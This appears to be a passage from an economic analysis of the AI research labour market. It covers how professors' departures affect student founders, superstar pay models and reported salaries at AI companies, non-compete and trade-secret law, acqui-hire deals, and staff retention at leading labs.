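Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, looked for such an effect in the companies that students later founded. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors at North American universities who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018. One moved in 2004 and 40 moved in 2018. Of these professors, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups, and 70 of the 211 also kept a university post. They then traced 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI start-ups, and compared universities that had lost more of their AI professors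 with those that had lost fewer. They controlled for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

When departures of tenured professors were higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), nearly 5 percent fewer graduates founded AI companies, and their companies raised about 20 percent, or $1.66 million, less in early funding. These effects came from departures four to six years before the students graduated, when most of them had not yet arrived. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect on how many founded companies. This pattern would be expected if the harm came from lost teaching, because students who had overlapped with a professor had already learned something.

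Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. Graduates of the affected universities did not found fewer software companies outside AI, as they would be expected to if the university or its city had been in decline. Winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships kept enrolling at these universities, so the best students had probably not gone elsewhere. The study is still far from an experiment, and the average university produced fewer than one AI founder a year, so a few people could shift the results. The study also did not measure the ability to train frontier models, which is a different skill from founding a company.

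Academics and companies disagree about how much harm companies do by hiring professors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, warned that universities cannot match industry salaries, and the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia asked who would train the next generation. Google replied that it had given more than $250 million to academic research since 2005, that it hosts visiting professors and doctoral students, and that many professors it hired had returned to their universities, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute.

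Recent departures seem to support Google's side. Of the professors whom computing departments lost in 2025, only 7.5 percent went to industry, while 39 percent retired and 38 percent moved to other academic posts, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. But the count covers all of computing and treats a famous AI professor the same as anyone else. Gofman and Jin found that departing professors accounted for about 5 percent of citations to AI professors at their universities between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19 percent by 2018. The count also misses people who never became professors. The most common reason departments gave for unfilled posts in 2025, in 46 percent of cases, was that candidates had turned the job down. Some of them presumably went to companies, though the survey does not show how many. The harm to teaching is probably real but concentrated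 in the top departments, where Gofman and Jin found the largest effect.

### People who retrain

The equation above has only one way in, through the full training. In reality a physicist or mathematician who already has a doctorate can move into AI, and for that person the delay is only the time it takes to retrain, such as the six months of OpenAI's residency. Adding these people to the equation gives

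S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + E(t − L) + R(t − r)

where R is the number who start retraining in a year and r is the time retraining takes. If 500 people a year begin a one-year retraining today in the imaginary country, it will have 8,937 researchers in year six instead of 6,629, and the gap will be 15,197 instead of 17,505. That is a modest improvement, but by then doubling the six-year intake has achieved nothing. An appendix to another National Academies report makes the same point about engineers: the more people can adjust without long training, the sooner supply catches up with demand. Immigration can work just as quickly, because the people who arrive are already trained.

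The boundary between AI and neighbouring fields is also blurred. Some of the AI professors in Gofman and Jin's data worked in mathematics departments, and Stanford HAI counts degrees in applied mathematics and condensed matter physics as relevant to AI. There are no good figures on how many people move into AI from other fields each year. The recent fall in physics enrolment will reduce their number only slowly, because most people who could now retrain already have their degrees.

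The equation leaves out how the number of supervisors limits retraining. Physicists who switch to AI need supervision just as new graduates do, and a company can't take on fifty times as many trainees with the same few supervisors.

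## Why a few people are paid so much

A company that needs an experienced researcher this year cannot wait for someone to finish training, so it bids for people who already have the experience. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some people hundreds of millions of dollars each. Economists had explained decades earlier how pay could become so uneven, in work on singers and chief executives.

### Small differences in skill

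Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) names two conditions under which a few people earn most of the money in a field. First, customers don't see several mediocre performances as a substitute for an excellent one. Second, the performer can reach a much larger audience with little extra work, as a singer does by making a recording. When both conditions hold, a slightly better singer can take most of the market, and earnings rise much faster than talent.

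AI research meets both conditions fairly well. Ten weak ideas for training a model rarely add up to one good one, and a method costs no more to invent if the company then uses it on 100,000 chips instead of 100. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and a researcher finds a way to get the same results for 1 percent less. The method saves

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

a year. At a company with a $100 million budget, the same method would save $1 million. The larger budget is realistic, since Anthropic now spends more than that in a year. Its commitments to buy computing come to roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and 1 percent of that is $8 billion, though the spending will take years.

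This doesn't make $100 million a sensible salary, because nobody knows in advance who will find the method. By this calculation, a researcher with a one-in-ten chance of finding it this year is worth $10 million, and less if a colleague would have found it a few months later. The company also has no reason to pay the full value if it can hire somebody nearly as good for much less, so pay depends on the next-best person and on who else is bidding.

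Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, built a model of this bidding for chief executives. A better executive raises a company's value by a larger percentage, which is worth more dollars at a larger company. The largest company therefore outbids the others for the best executive, the second largest gets the second best, and so on down. The model's central equation is

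w′(n) = C × S(n)^γ × T′(n)

where n is the rank of both executive and company, w is pay, S is the company's size, T is talent, C sets how much talent matters, and γ sets how fast its effect grows with size. The primes mean the change from one rank to the next. In words, the extra pay for being one rank better equals the extra talent at that step, multiplied by the size of the company at that step.

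An invented example shows how the steps add up. Three AI companies each want one researcher, and researcher C could earn $1 million elsewhere.

| Company | Yearly computing budget | Researcher hired | Share of budget the researcher saves | Least the company must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1 billion | C | 2.0% | $1 million |
| Medium | $4 billion | B | 2.5% | $6 million |
| Large | $10 billion | A | 3.0% | $26 million |

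Hiring B instead of C would save Small 0.5 percent of its budget, or $5 million, so Small would pay B up to $6 million, and Medium has to match that. Hiring A instead of B would save Medium $20 million, so Medium would pay A up to $26 million, and Large has to match that. A is one and a half times as good as C but earns 26 times as much. Large still does well, because A saves it $50 million more than B would.

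If Medium's budget doubles, A's pay rises to at least $46 million, although A has learned nothing new. Something similar probably happened in 2025, when Meta, which had plenty of money and computing power, decided to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

Gabaix and Landier estimated that the differences in talent between chief executives were tiny. If the 250th-largest American company could have replaced its chief executive with the best one at the same salary, its value would have risen by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million for a company worth $25 billion. Yet the best executive earned over 500 percent more than the 250th, because much larger companies were also bidding for the best.

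The model fits some periods much better than others. Executive pay and the value of large American companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that the two continued to move together. Company values fell by 17 percent in 2007–2009 and pay fell by 28 percent, then values rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. But pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, which Gabaix and Landier admit their basic model cannot explain. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* applied their method and found no evidence that talent pools explain the overall rise in pay.

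A bigger problem with using the model as evidence about AI is that Gabaix and Landier did not measure talent. They used pay and company size to calculate how much talent would have to differ to justify the pay. The model shows that huge salaries can be rational even when skill differs only slightly, but it cannot show that the people who earn them are better.

### What companies have paid

The firmest figures come from company accounts. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Salaries made up £87 million of this and shares £168 million, or roughly £790,000 and £1.5 million per person, according to *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) ("OpenAI's London branch paid over £2.3 million a head last year, rivalling Premier League stars"),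 an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a Guardian story. The overall average a year earlier was £1.1 million. The office also has sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, and the highest pay goes to researchers, so many researchers presumably earn more than the average.

Anthropic reported $1.7 billion of employee compensation for the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of its $17 billion revenue (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is an average of $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The average covers everyone from researchers to sales staff.

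Pay figures that include shares are hard to interpret. Employees usually receive their shares in instalments over several years (vesting) and lose the remainder if they leave early. American accounting rules generally spread the cost over the same years, using the shares' value on the day of the grant. If the share price triples, the employee gets three times what the accounts record. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and at $852 billion a little over a year later, so a $1 million grant from the earlier date would have grown to about $2.8 million, ignoring dilution. Much of the wealth of OpenAI's staff therefore comes from the rise in the value of their shares, not from the pay OpenAI originally agreed to.

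Until recently, staff could not easily spend it either. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, its shares had never traded on a public market, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Employees of companies without publicly traded shares mostly sell when the company arranges a sale, and these sales have become very large. OpenAI bought back nearly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in August 2026, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* ("OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion of shares from employees"). Two months earlier, Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion.

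Press reports based on unnamed sources or leaked documents are somewhat less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, broadly in line with the British accounts. The Verge reported that in August 2025, at the height of Meta's recruiting, OpenAI gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers retention grants, which are extra pay that people collect only if they stay. The grants ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, paid in instalments over two years.

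Meta's offers to individuals are the best-known pay figures, but also the least certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a few senior people had offers of that size, and that the money was not all an upfront bonus. Lucas Beyer, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million in cash and shares over four years, or about $62 million a year.

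The largest figure comes from an offer that Andrew Tulloch declined. According to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) ("Star AI researcher once offered $1.5 billion by Zuckerberg announces he is leaving Meta"), which relays the Wall Street Journal, Meta offered him a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and very strong share performance. He joined Meta some months later on undisclosed pay and left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, adds that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its new models and assistant. Meta disputed the newspaper's account of the offer in 2025. Kabir nevertheless writes that Meta "recruited" a researcher, apparently Tulloch, with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

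Pay at Chinese companies is known mainly from advertisements and rumour, and even the rumoured figures are mostly far below Meta's reported offers. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised a research post at up to 1.54 million yuan (about $210,000) a year, not counting any shares. Chinese media reported that Xiaomi's founder had offered Luo Fuli, who later took over its model laboratory, around 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year, but neither side confirmed it. Tencent publicly denied a story that it was paying Yao Shunyu, a researcher from OpenAI, 100 million yuan, though he later joined the company.

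### Whether high pay proves scarcity

Pay can be very high even when no employer struggles to hire at the going rate. In the example with three companies, each company fills its one post, and A still earns 26 times as much as C. High pay at the top therefore shows only that bidders with large budgets believe the best people are better than the next best, not that there is a general shortage of people who can do AI research. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division while sparing the group that contained its expensive new recruits.

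The belief may be wrong, or employers may have tested too few people. In his lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026), the labour economist David Autor asks how much of the scarcity of talent is real and how much comes from failing to discover it. If companies hire only people who have already proved themselves elsewhere, those people can command high pay even when they are mediocre, because nobody has given others a chance. DeepSeek's success with newcomers suggests that some of the scarcity in AI came from failing to discover talent. But a company that tries out newcomers bears the cost of those who fail, and rivals can hire away those who succeed, so each company would prefer that others do the testing.

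Companies may also pay to keep people away from competitors. If Large hires A, it saves money and denies Medium a saving of $20 million. A company with this motive would pay more for a rival's employee than for an equally good person at a university, and would care little what the recruit did afterwards. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's new group more computing power per researcher than any competitor had, and a company that only wanted to deprive its rivals would have little reason to give its recruits so many chips. The promise is weak evidence against the motive, though, because it was also a recruiting pitch. The number of chips the recruits actually got would be better evidence, but Meta has not published it.

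Famous researchers also help to raise money. Thinking Machines Lab, which Tulloch co-founded with former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product. Investors had little to judge it by except its people. If companies hired mainly to impress investors, they would announce the hires widely, time them to funding rounds and favour well-known researchers over equally able unknown ones. Meta did announce its new team by name. But most of the pay figures came from leaks, and companies also give large grants to people few investors have heard of, as OpenAI did with its thousand researchers and engineers.

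Inflated share prices are harder to rule out as a cause of high pay. A company whose shares have tripled can make an enormous offer without spending much cash. If share prices were the main cause, pay should fall when they fall, as executive pay did in 2007–2009. But that fall fits the matching model equally well, because a smaller company gains less from the same talent. Gabaix and Landier also note that part of an executive's talent may be improving how investors see the company, a skill that could be worth more when investors are too optimistic.

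Cash pay is a better test, and OpenAI's average British salary of about £790,000 would be very high even if the shares were worthless. But AI companies can pay such salaries partly because investors have given them so much money. The best test would be a long slump in funding. If companies cut computing budgets and other staff but kept paying the same few people high salaries, skill would be the more likely cause.

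These explanations can all be partly true. One company's mistake can also raise pay at other companies, which Gabaix and Landier call contagion. If Medium wrongly believes that A would save it a full percentage point more than B, when the real difference is half a point, it will offer A up to $46 million. Large must match that offer even though it has judged A correctly. High pay at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be partly due to Meta's estimate of what their staff are worth.

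### How much one person matters

A company cannot easily measure what a star contributes, because stars tend to work with good colleagues and plenty of money. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It tracked the publications of more than 5,000 of their coauthors and compared them with those of similar coauthors of stars who had not died. Since the deaths had nothing to do with how the coauthors' work was going, any gap in output that opened between the two groups afterwards was probably due to the loss of the star.

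The collaborators' output, adjusted for the quality of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Each star had about 47 collaborators in the sample, so the loss was roughly equal to the whole output of two to four of them, on top of the star's own work. The fall was larger for collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's, while being in the same building as the star made less difference. This suggests that collaborators were hurt mainly by losing the star's ideas.

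An effect of 5 to 8 percent is much larger than the 0.016 percent that Gabaix and Landier found for executives, although the two figures measure different things. An effect that size on a $10 billion budget would easily justify a very high salary. But publishing in the life sciences is different from making a training run more efficient, and a university rarely replaces someone as quickly as an AI company would. A later study by Azoulay and two colleagues found that after a star died, people who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more in the star's subfield, and much of the new work was highly cited. So stars evidently discourage some outsiders from working in their subfield, even though they help the people around them.

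Many people in AI think computing power matters more than any individual. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. It also found that growth in computing power contributed even more to progress. At that pace of improvement in methods, the whole field achieves a 1 percent saving in about three and a half days. If others will soon find the same saving, the person who finds it first gives the company a head start of less than a week.

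This weakens the case for paying one person $100 million for one idea, but it doesn't make talent cheap. In the matching model, a researcher's value is a percentage of the budget, so pay at the top should rise as companies buy more chips. Researchers seem to see this connection too. Zuckerberg told The Information in 2025 that the people he was recruiting asked for as few subordinates and as many chips as possible.

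The best evidence that teams matter comes from Wall Street. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed stock analysts whom clients had ranked among the best in their industries. Those who changed employers did worse immediately and for at least five years afterwards. The decline was steepest among those who moved alone or went to a weaker firm. Analysts who brought colleagues with them or joined a stronger firm showed no significant decline. An AI researcher depends on other people's code and data pipelines at least as much as an analyst depends on a research department, so a company that pays full price for a star may get much less than the star's old employer did.

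## Moves between companies

Star analysts often did worse after changing firms, but AI companies keep making offers to each other's researchers, and many accept. How fast researchers can move depends mostly on where they work. A researcher in San Francisco can resign and start at a competitor the next day, while one in the same job in London may have to wait a year.

### One move, step by step

A move begins with an approach, sometimes from the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg often made offers personally during Meta's hiring drive in 2025, according to OODA Loop. Companies are barred from agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements until the US Justice Department sued in 2010, and the four later paid $415 million to settle a claim by their employees.

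A rival company's offer has to make up for the shares the researcher will lose by leaving. Suppose a researcher received 40,000 shares at $100 each, paid out over four years, and the price has risen to $300 after one year. The 30,000 shares still to come are worth $9 million, so a rival must offer about that much before the researcher gains anything by moving. A rising share price therefore makes people less likely to leave, even where the law allows them to. The prospect of a rising price also attracts people to companies they expect to go public.

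When deciding whether to move, researchers consider computing power, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, as well as pay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Their current employer can make a counter-offer, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached.

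Most American employees can resign and leave at once, though two weeks' notice is customary. British contracts for senior staff often require three months' notice or more, and the employer may tell the person to spend that time at home on full pay (garden leave). A non-compete clause, which bars someone from joining a rival for a set time, starts only when the job ends. Unless the contract deducts the garden leave, three months' notice and a 12-month clause add up to 15 months, long enough for an AI company to release a new generation of models.

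At the new company, the researcher may use general skill and experience but may not bring code, documents or trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The rule is much clearer for files than for tacit knowledge, because researchers can't make themselves forget that an expensive experiment failed.

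### What the law says about non-competes

California has banned non-competes since the nineteenth century. *Section 16600* (2024) of the California Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, and an amendment in force since January 2024 adds that this covers employment clauses "no matter how narrowly tailored". According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the three exceptions concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership or a limited liability company. A company that buys a start-up outright can therefore bar the selling owners from competing, but not an engineer it hires.

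A companion provision, Business and Professions Code section 16600.5, covers contracts signed elsewhere. An employer who tries to enforce a void clause commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue for damages and legal fees. In principle this protects a researcher who moves from London to San Francisco, but a British court need not apply Californian law, so the move could still be risky for someone with a home or family in Britain.

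English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate business interests, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, cites a government estimate that about 5 million employees in Great Britain had a non-compete, typically lasting around six months.

The terms reported at Google DeepMind are similar or stricter. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, which relays a Business Insider report, former employees said six-month non-compete clauses were common, including for people who worked on Gemini, and some senior researchers had one-year ones. Google called its terms standard market practice. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director by then at Microsoft, said staff contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape their notice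 periods and non-competes. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had an interest in publicising this.

The British government is again considering reform of non-competes. One option would limit them to three months at companies with more than 250 employees and six months at smaller ones, according to Freshfields. That would cut DeepMind's reported terms by at least half. But Mishcon de Reya notes that garden leave would remain lawful under the proposals. A rich company could therefore replace much of the lost time with longer paid notice, which a start-up would find harder to afford.

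The United States has no national ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule in 2024 that would have prohibited nearly all of them, but a Texas court blocked it that August. The FTC dropped its appeal on 5 September 2025 and now pursues individual companies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A bill introduced in the House in October 2026 would ban non-competes for lower-paid workers, reportedly those earning up to $100,000 a year (EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026)). Hardly anyone who trains frontier models earns that little, so state law would still govern their non-competes if the bill passed.

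### What non-competes do to an industry

Many people credit California's ban on non-compete agreements with some of Silicon Valley's success. The law professor Ronald Gilson made the best-known version of this argument in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), which compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the cluster of technology companies around Boston. Both had strong companies, but Silicon Valley thrived while Route 128 declined.

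Gilson argues that written information can travel anywhere, but tacit knowledge travels mainly with the people who have it. When engineers change jobs or found companies, their know-how spreads through the district, and every company there can build on it. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, had already explained Silicon Valley's advantage this way, but she attributed the job-hopping to a relaxed Californian culture. Gilson thinks the law came first, because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not.

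Each company would like to stop its own staff from joining competitors while hiring freely from them. If every company restricts its staff, none can hire from the others, and the whole district loses. California's ban on non-compete agreements took this choice away from companies before Silicon Valley existed. The ban dates from the 1870s, when the new state was sorting out a mixture of Spanish, Mexican and English law, and nobody designed it to solve this problem.

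A comparison of two regions can't separate the law's effect from the effects of their other differences, and Gilson warned other states against simply copying the rule. If employees can take ideas with them when they leave, a company has less reason to pay for developing those ideas, and in some industries the lost investment may outweigh the benefit of spreading them.

A better test comes from Michigan, which had banned non-competes since 1905. In 1985 the legislature repealed the ban as part of a general reform of competition law, apparently without noticing. A local lawyer recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used the repeal to study what happens when non-competes suddenly become enforceable.

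They followed inventors who had patented before the change, in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. When two successive patents by the same person belonged to different employers, they counted a move. In a draft of the study, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) had 98,468 inventors with 372,908 patents and 27,478 moves within a state. They then compared how the rate of moving changed in Michigan with how it changed in the other states:

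effect = (Michigan after ÷ Michigan before) ÷ (others after ÷ others before)

In the draft, this ratio was about 0.80 for inventors outside the car industry, so they moved at a rate 19.8 percent lower than they otherwise would have. Michigan's inventors still moved at least as often as before. For example, if 5 in 100 inventors moved each year everywhere before 1985, and the rate elsewhere then doubled to 10 in 100, a ratio of 0.80 would mean that Michigan's rate rose only to 8 in 100.

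The fall was larger for people with narrow specialisms and for those whose work built heavily on their own employer's patents. This would be worrying for AI researchers bound by an enforceable non-compete. A programmer with general skills can work at a bank until the non-compete expires, but for someone who knows how to scale up reinforcement learning, nearly every suitable employer would be a competitor.

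The study's weak point is its use of patents to track jobs, since patents miss people who don't patent and don't show exactly when someone moved. The state's car industry was also volatile, and inventors at its car companies became more mobile over the period. The effect may also have faded, since one of the lawyers said that judges later "got sick of noncompetes" and that employers realised the clauses also stopped them from hiring.

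Newer studies use many changes in state law instead of one. Reinmuth and Rockall found that after a typical increase in the enforceability of noncompete agreements, the share of inventors changing employers fell by 31 percent within five years, and corporate patenting fell by about 14 percent. In young technological fields, it fell by 32 percent. Companies also cited other companies' patents less and their own more, which is consistent with new recruits bringing in less knowledge.

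Gilson's worry about investment has some support. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* that stricter enforcement of noncompetes encourages companies to spend more on research, but they still produce fewer patents. AI companies protect much of their work through secrecy, so fewer patents may not mean correspondingly worse models. The effect on people's moves should apply more directly to AI companies.

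### A trade-secret suit between AI companies

Where non-competes are void, a company that loses staff to a rival must rely mainly on trade-secret law. xAI sued OpenAI on these grounds in September 2025. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. She wrote that it described eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

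xAI's second attempt focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time. While OpenAI was recruiting him, Li gave a presentation about his work. xAI alleged that his slides described its training recipes, including which methods had worked best, and that the first page carried the words "confidential material".

Lin dismissed this version of the complaint too, in June 2026, and did not allow another. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring, and nothing in the complaint showed that OpenAI had asked for secrets or should have recognised any. Li might not have displayed the first page, and the interviewers could have taken "confidential" to refer to his promise to keep the recruitment private.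 Even if OpenAI had known it was receiving a secret, it would have broken the law only if it had actively acquired the secret, used it or disclosed it.

The court never decided whether Li revealed any secrets. OpenAI said that he never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing. If other courts follow Lin, employees who move will bear most of the legal risk, and a company that asks them only general questions will face little risk.

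Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, may show when hiring from a rival puts the company itself at legal risk. The suit also names two former Apple employees, one of them now OpenAI's chief hardware officer (South China Morning Post's *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets* (2026)). According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of candidates. If Apple can prove this, it would be much closer to the active conduct that xAI failed to show. But the case is about devices. More than 400 former Apple employees also work at OpenAI, so a few improper interviews would be little evidence about how most of them were hired.

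### Hiring a team without buying the company

A company that wants a whole team can buy the start-up that employs it, but a large purchase has to wait for competition authorities to review it. Since 2024 several companies have avoided much of the delay with license-and-hire deals, in which the buyer pays for a licence to the start-up's technology, hires its leaders and leaves the company in existence. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using and selling the technology. In the United States, a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't require advance notice to the authorities, whereas an exclusive one can, because it can count as buying an asset.

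| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | A company that turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 staff | The chatbot service and about 100 staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | The coding product and about 250 staff |

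Dividing the price of each deal by the number of people who moved gives about $9 million per person at Inflection, $60 million at Windsurf and $90 million at Character.AI. These figures are not salaries, because much of the money went to investors, who would otherwise have owned shares in a company that had lost its founders.

When a large company hires only some of a startup's staff, the employees left behind can do badly. Windsurf had been negotiating a sale to OpenAI for about $3 billion, and many staff expected to share in it. Google hired Windsurf's leaders instead, and the rest of the staff learned that Google was not taking them. Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive. Three days later, Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent, bought the rest of the company and gave all the remaining employees a share of the proceeds. Within weeks, it cut some of their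 jobs and offered the others buyouts.

Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger that it could review. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and was a weak competitor. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger but found that it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its review when national governments withdrew their requests for one.

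The FTC reportedly investigated whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review, and the Justice Department reportedly examined whether Google had done the same with Character.AI. American authorities have not reversed any of the three deals, and a reversal would be hard to carry out because they cannot order researchers to return to an employer they have left.

A company that hires researchers through a deal with another company may not keep them for long. Google's deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, who became a co-leader of Gemini. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

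### Who keeps staff and who loses them

Google DeepMind's position in the competition for talent has recently weakened the most. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). It found that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in spring 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026.

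The table shows Zeki's ratios beside older retention figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). SignalFire's figures cover employees hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The yearly loss assumes that the same share left in each of the two years.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly loss | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
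|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind comes second on retention but last on hires per leaver, partly because that ratio depends heavily on how fast a company grows. Suppose two companies each lose 10 of every 100 staff in a year. If one doubles in size, it must hire 110 people, or 11 per leaver. If the other grows by 10 percent, it hires 20, or two per leaver, though its staff are no more likely to leave. Since 2022, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year, OpenAI's by 97 percent and DeepMind's by 27 percent, according to Zeki.

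Slower growth alone may not explain DeepMind's decline. If it still grew by 27 percent a year while hiring two people per leaver, 27 of every 100 staff would be leaving each year, more than twice the older rate. If growth had slowed to 10 percent, only 10 would be leaving. Staff Nolan interviewed gave reasons to suspect more people are leaving, including low morale, aggressive offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. Some researchers had joined to do open-ended science but found themselves building products.

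In the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. SignalFire had already found in 2025 that engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way, and eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic. Anthropic was then young and growing quickly, so SignalFire expected some imbalance, though not one this large.

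The figures for xAI and the newest start-ups are mostly counts of well-known people. At least half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026. Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year, most recently Lilian Weng, who was returning to OpenAI, according to Axios. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025.

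### Spreading methods or gathering teams

These moves make it hard for any company to keep a useful method to itself. If k people understand a method and each has a probability p of joining a rival within a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

DeepMind used to lose about 12 percent of its staff a year, and 60 percent of its recent leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. That gives each person about a 7 percent chance of moving to one of those three companies in a given year. The chance that at least one person who understands a method will make such a move that year is 77 percent if 20 people understand it and 30 percent if only five do. Friends tend to leave together, so a year with no such moves is likelier than this calculation implies. Most leavers presumably keep their former employer's secrets, but even a person who reveals nothing can steer a new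 team away from an approach that has already failed.

Staff who leave also start competing companies. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of the leading companies. A one-year non-compete might only have delayed them, but they would have lost a year when very few people were building large models. Former DeepMind staff have started several companies, including Reflection AI and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

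But founding a serious competitor has become very expensive. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Few people can raise that much, and a founder who can't match the computing power of a large company may eventually go to work for one. The freedom to leave an employer made Anthropic possible, but it also lets richer companies hire away a start-up's founders, as happened at Thinking Machines Lab.

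On balance, free movement has probably helped competition at the frontier more than it has harmed it. Several studies and Anthropic's success support the idea that it spreads know-how, and companies that gather expensive teams often fail to keep them. But the benefit goes mainly to companies that already have a great deal of computing power, since hiring an experienced researcher does not give a small start-up access to 100,000 chips.

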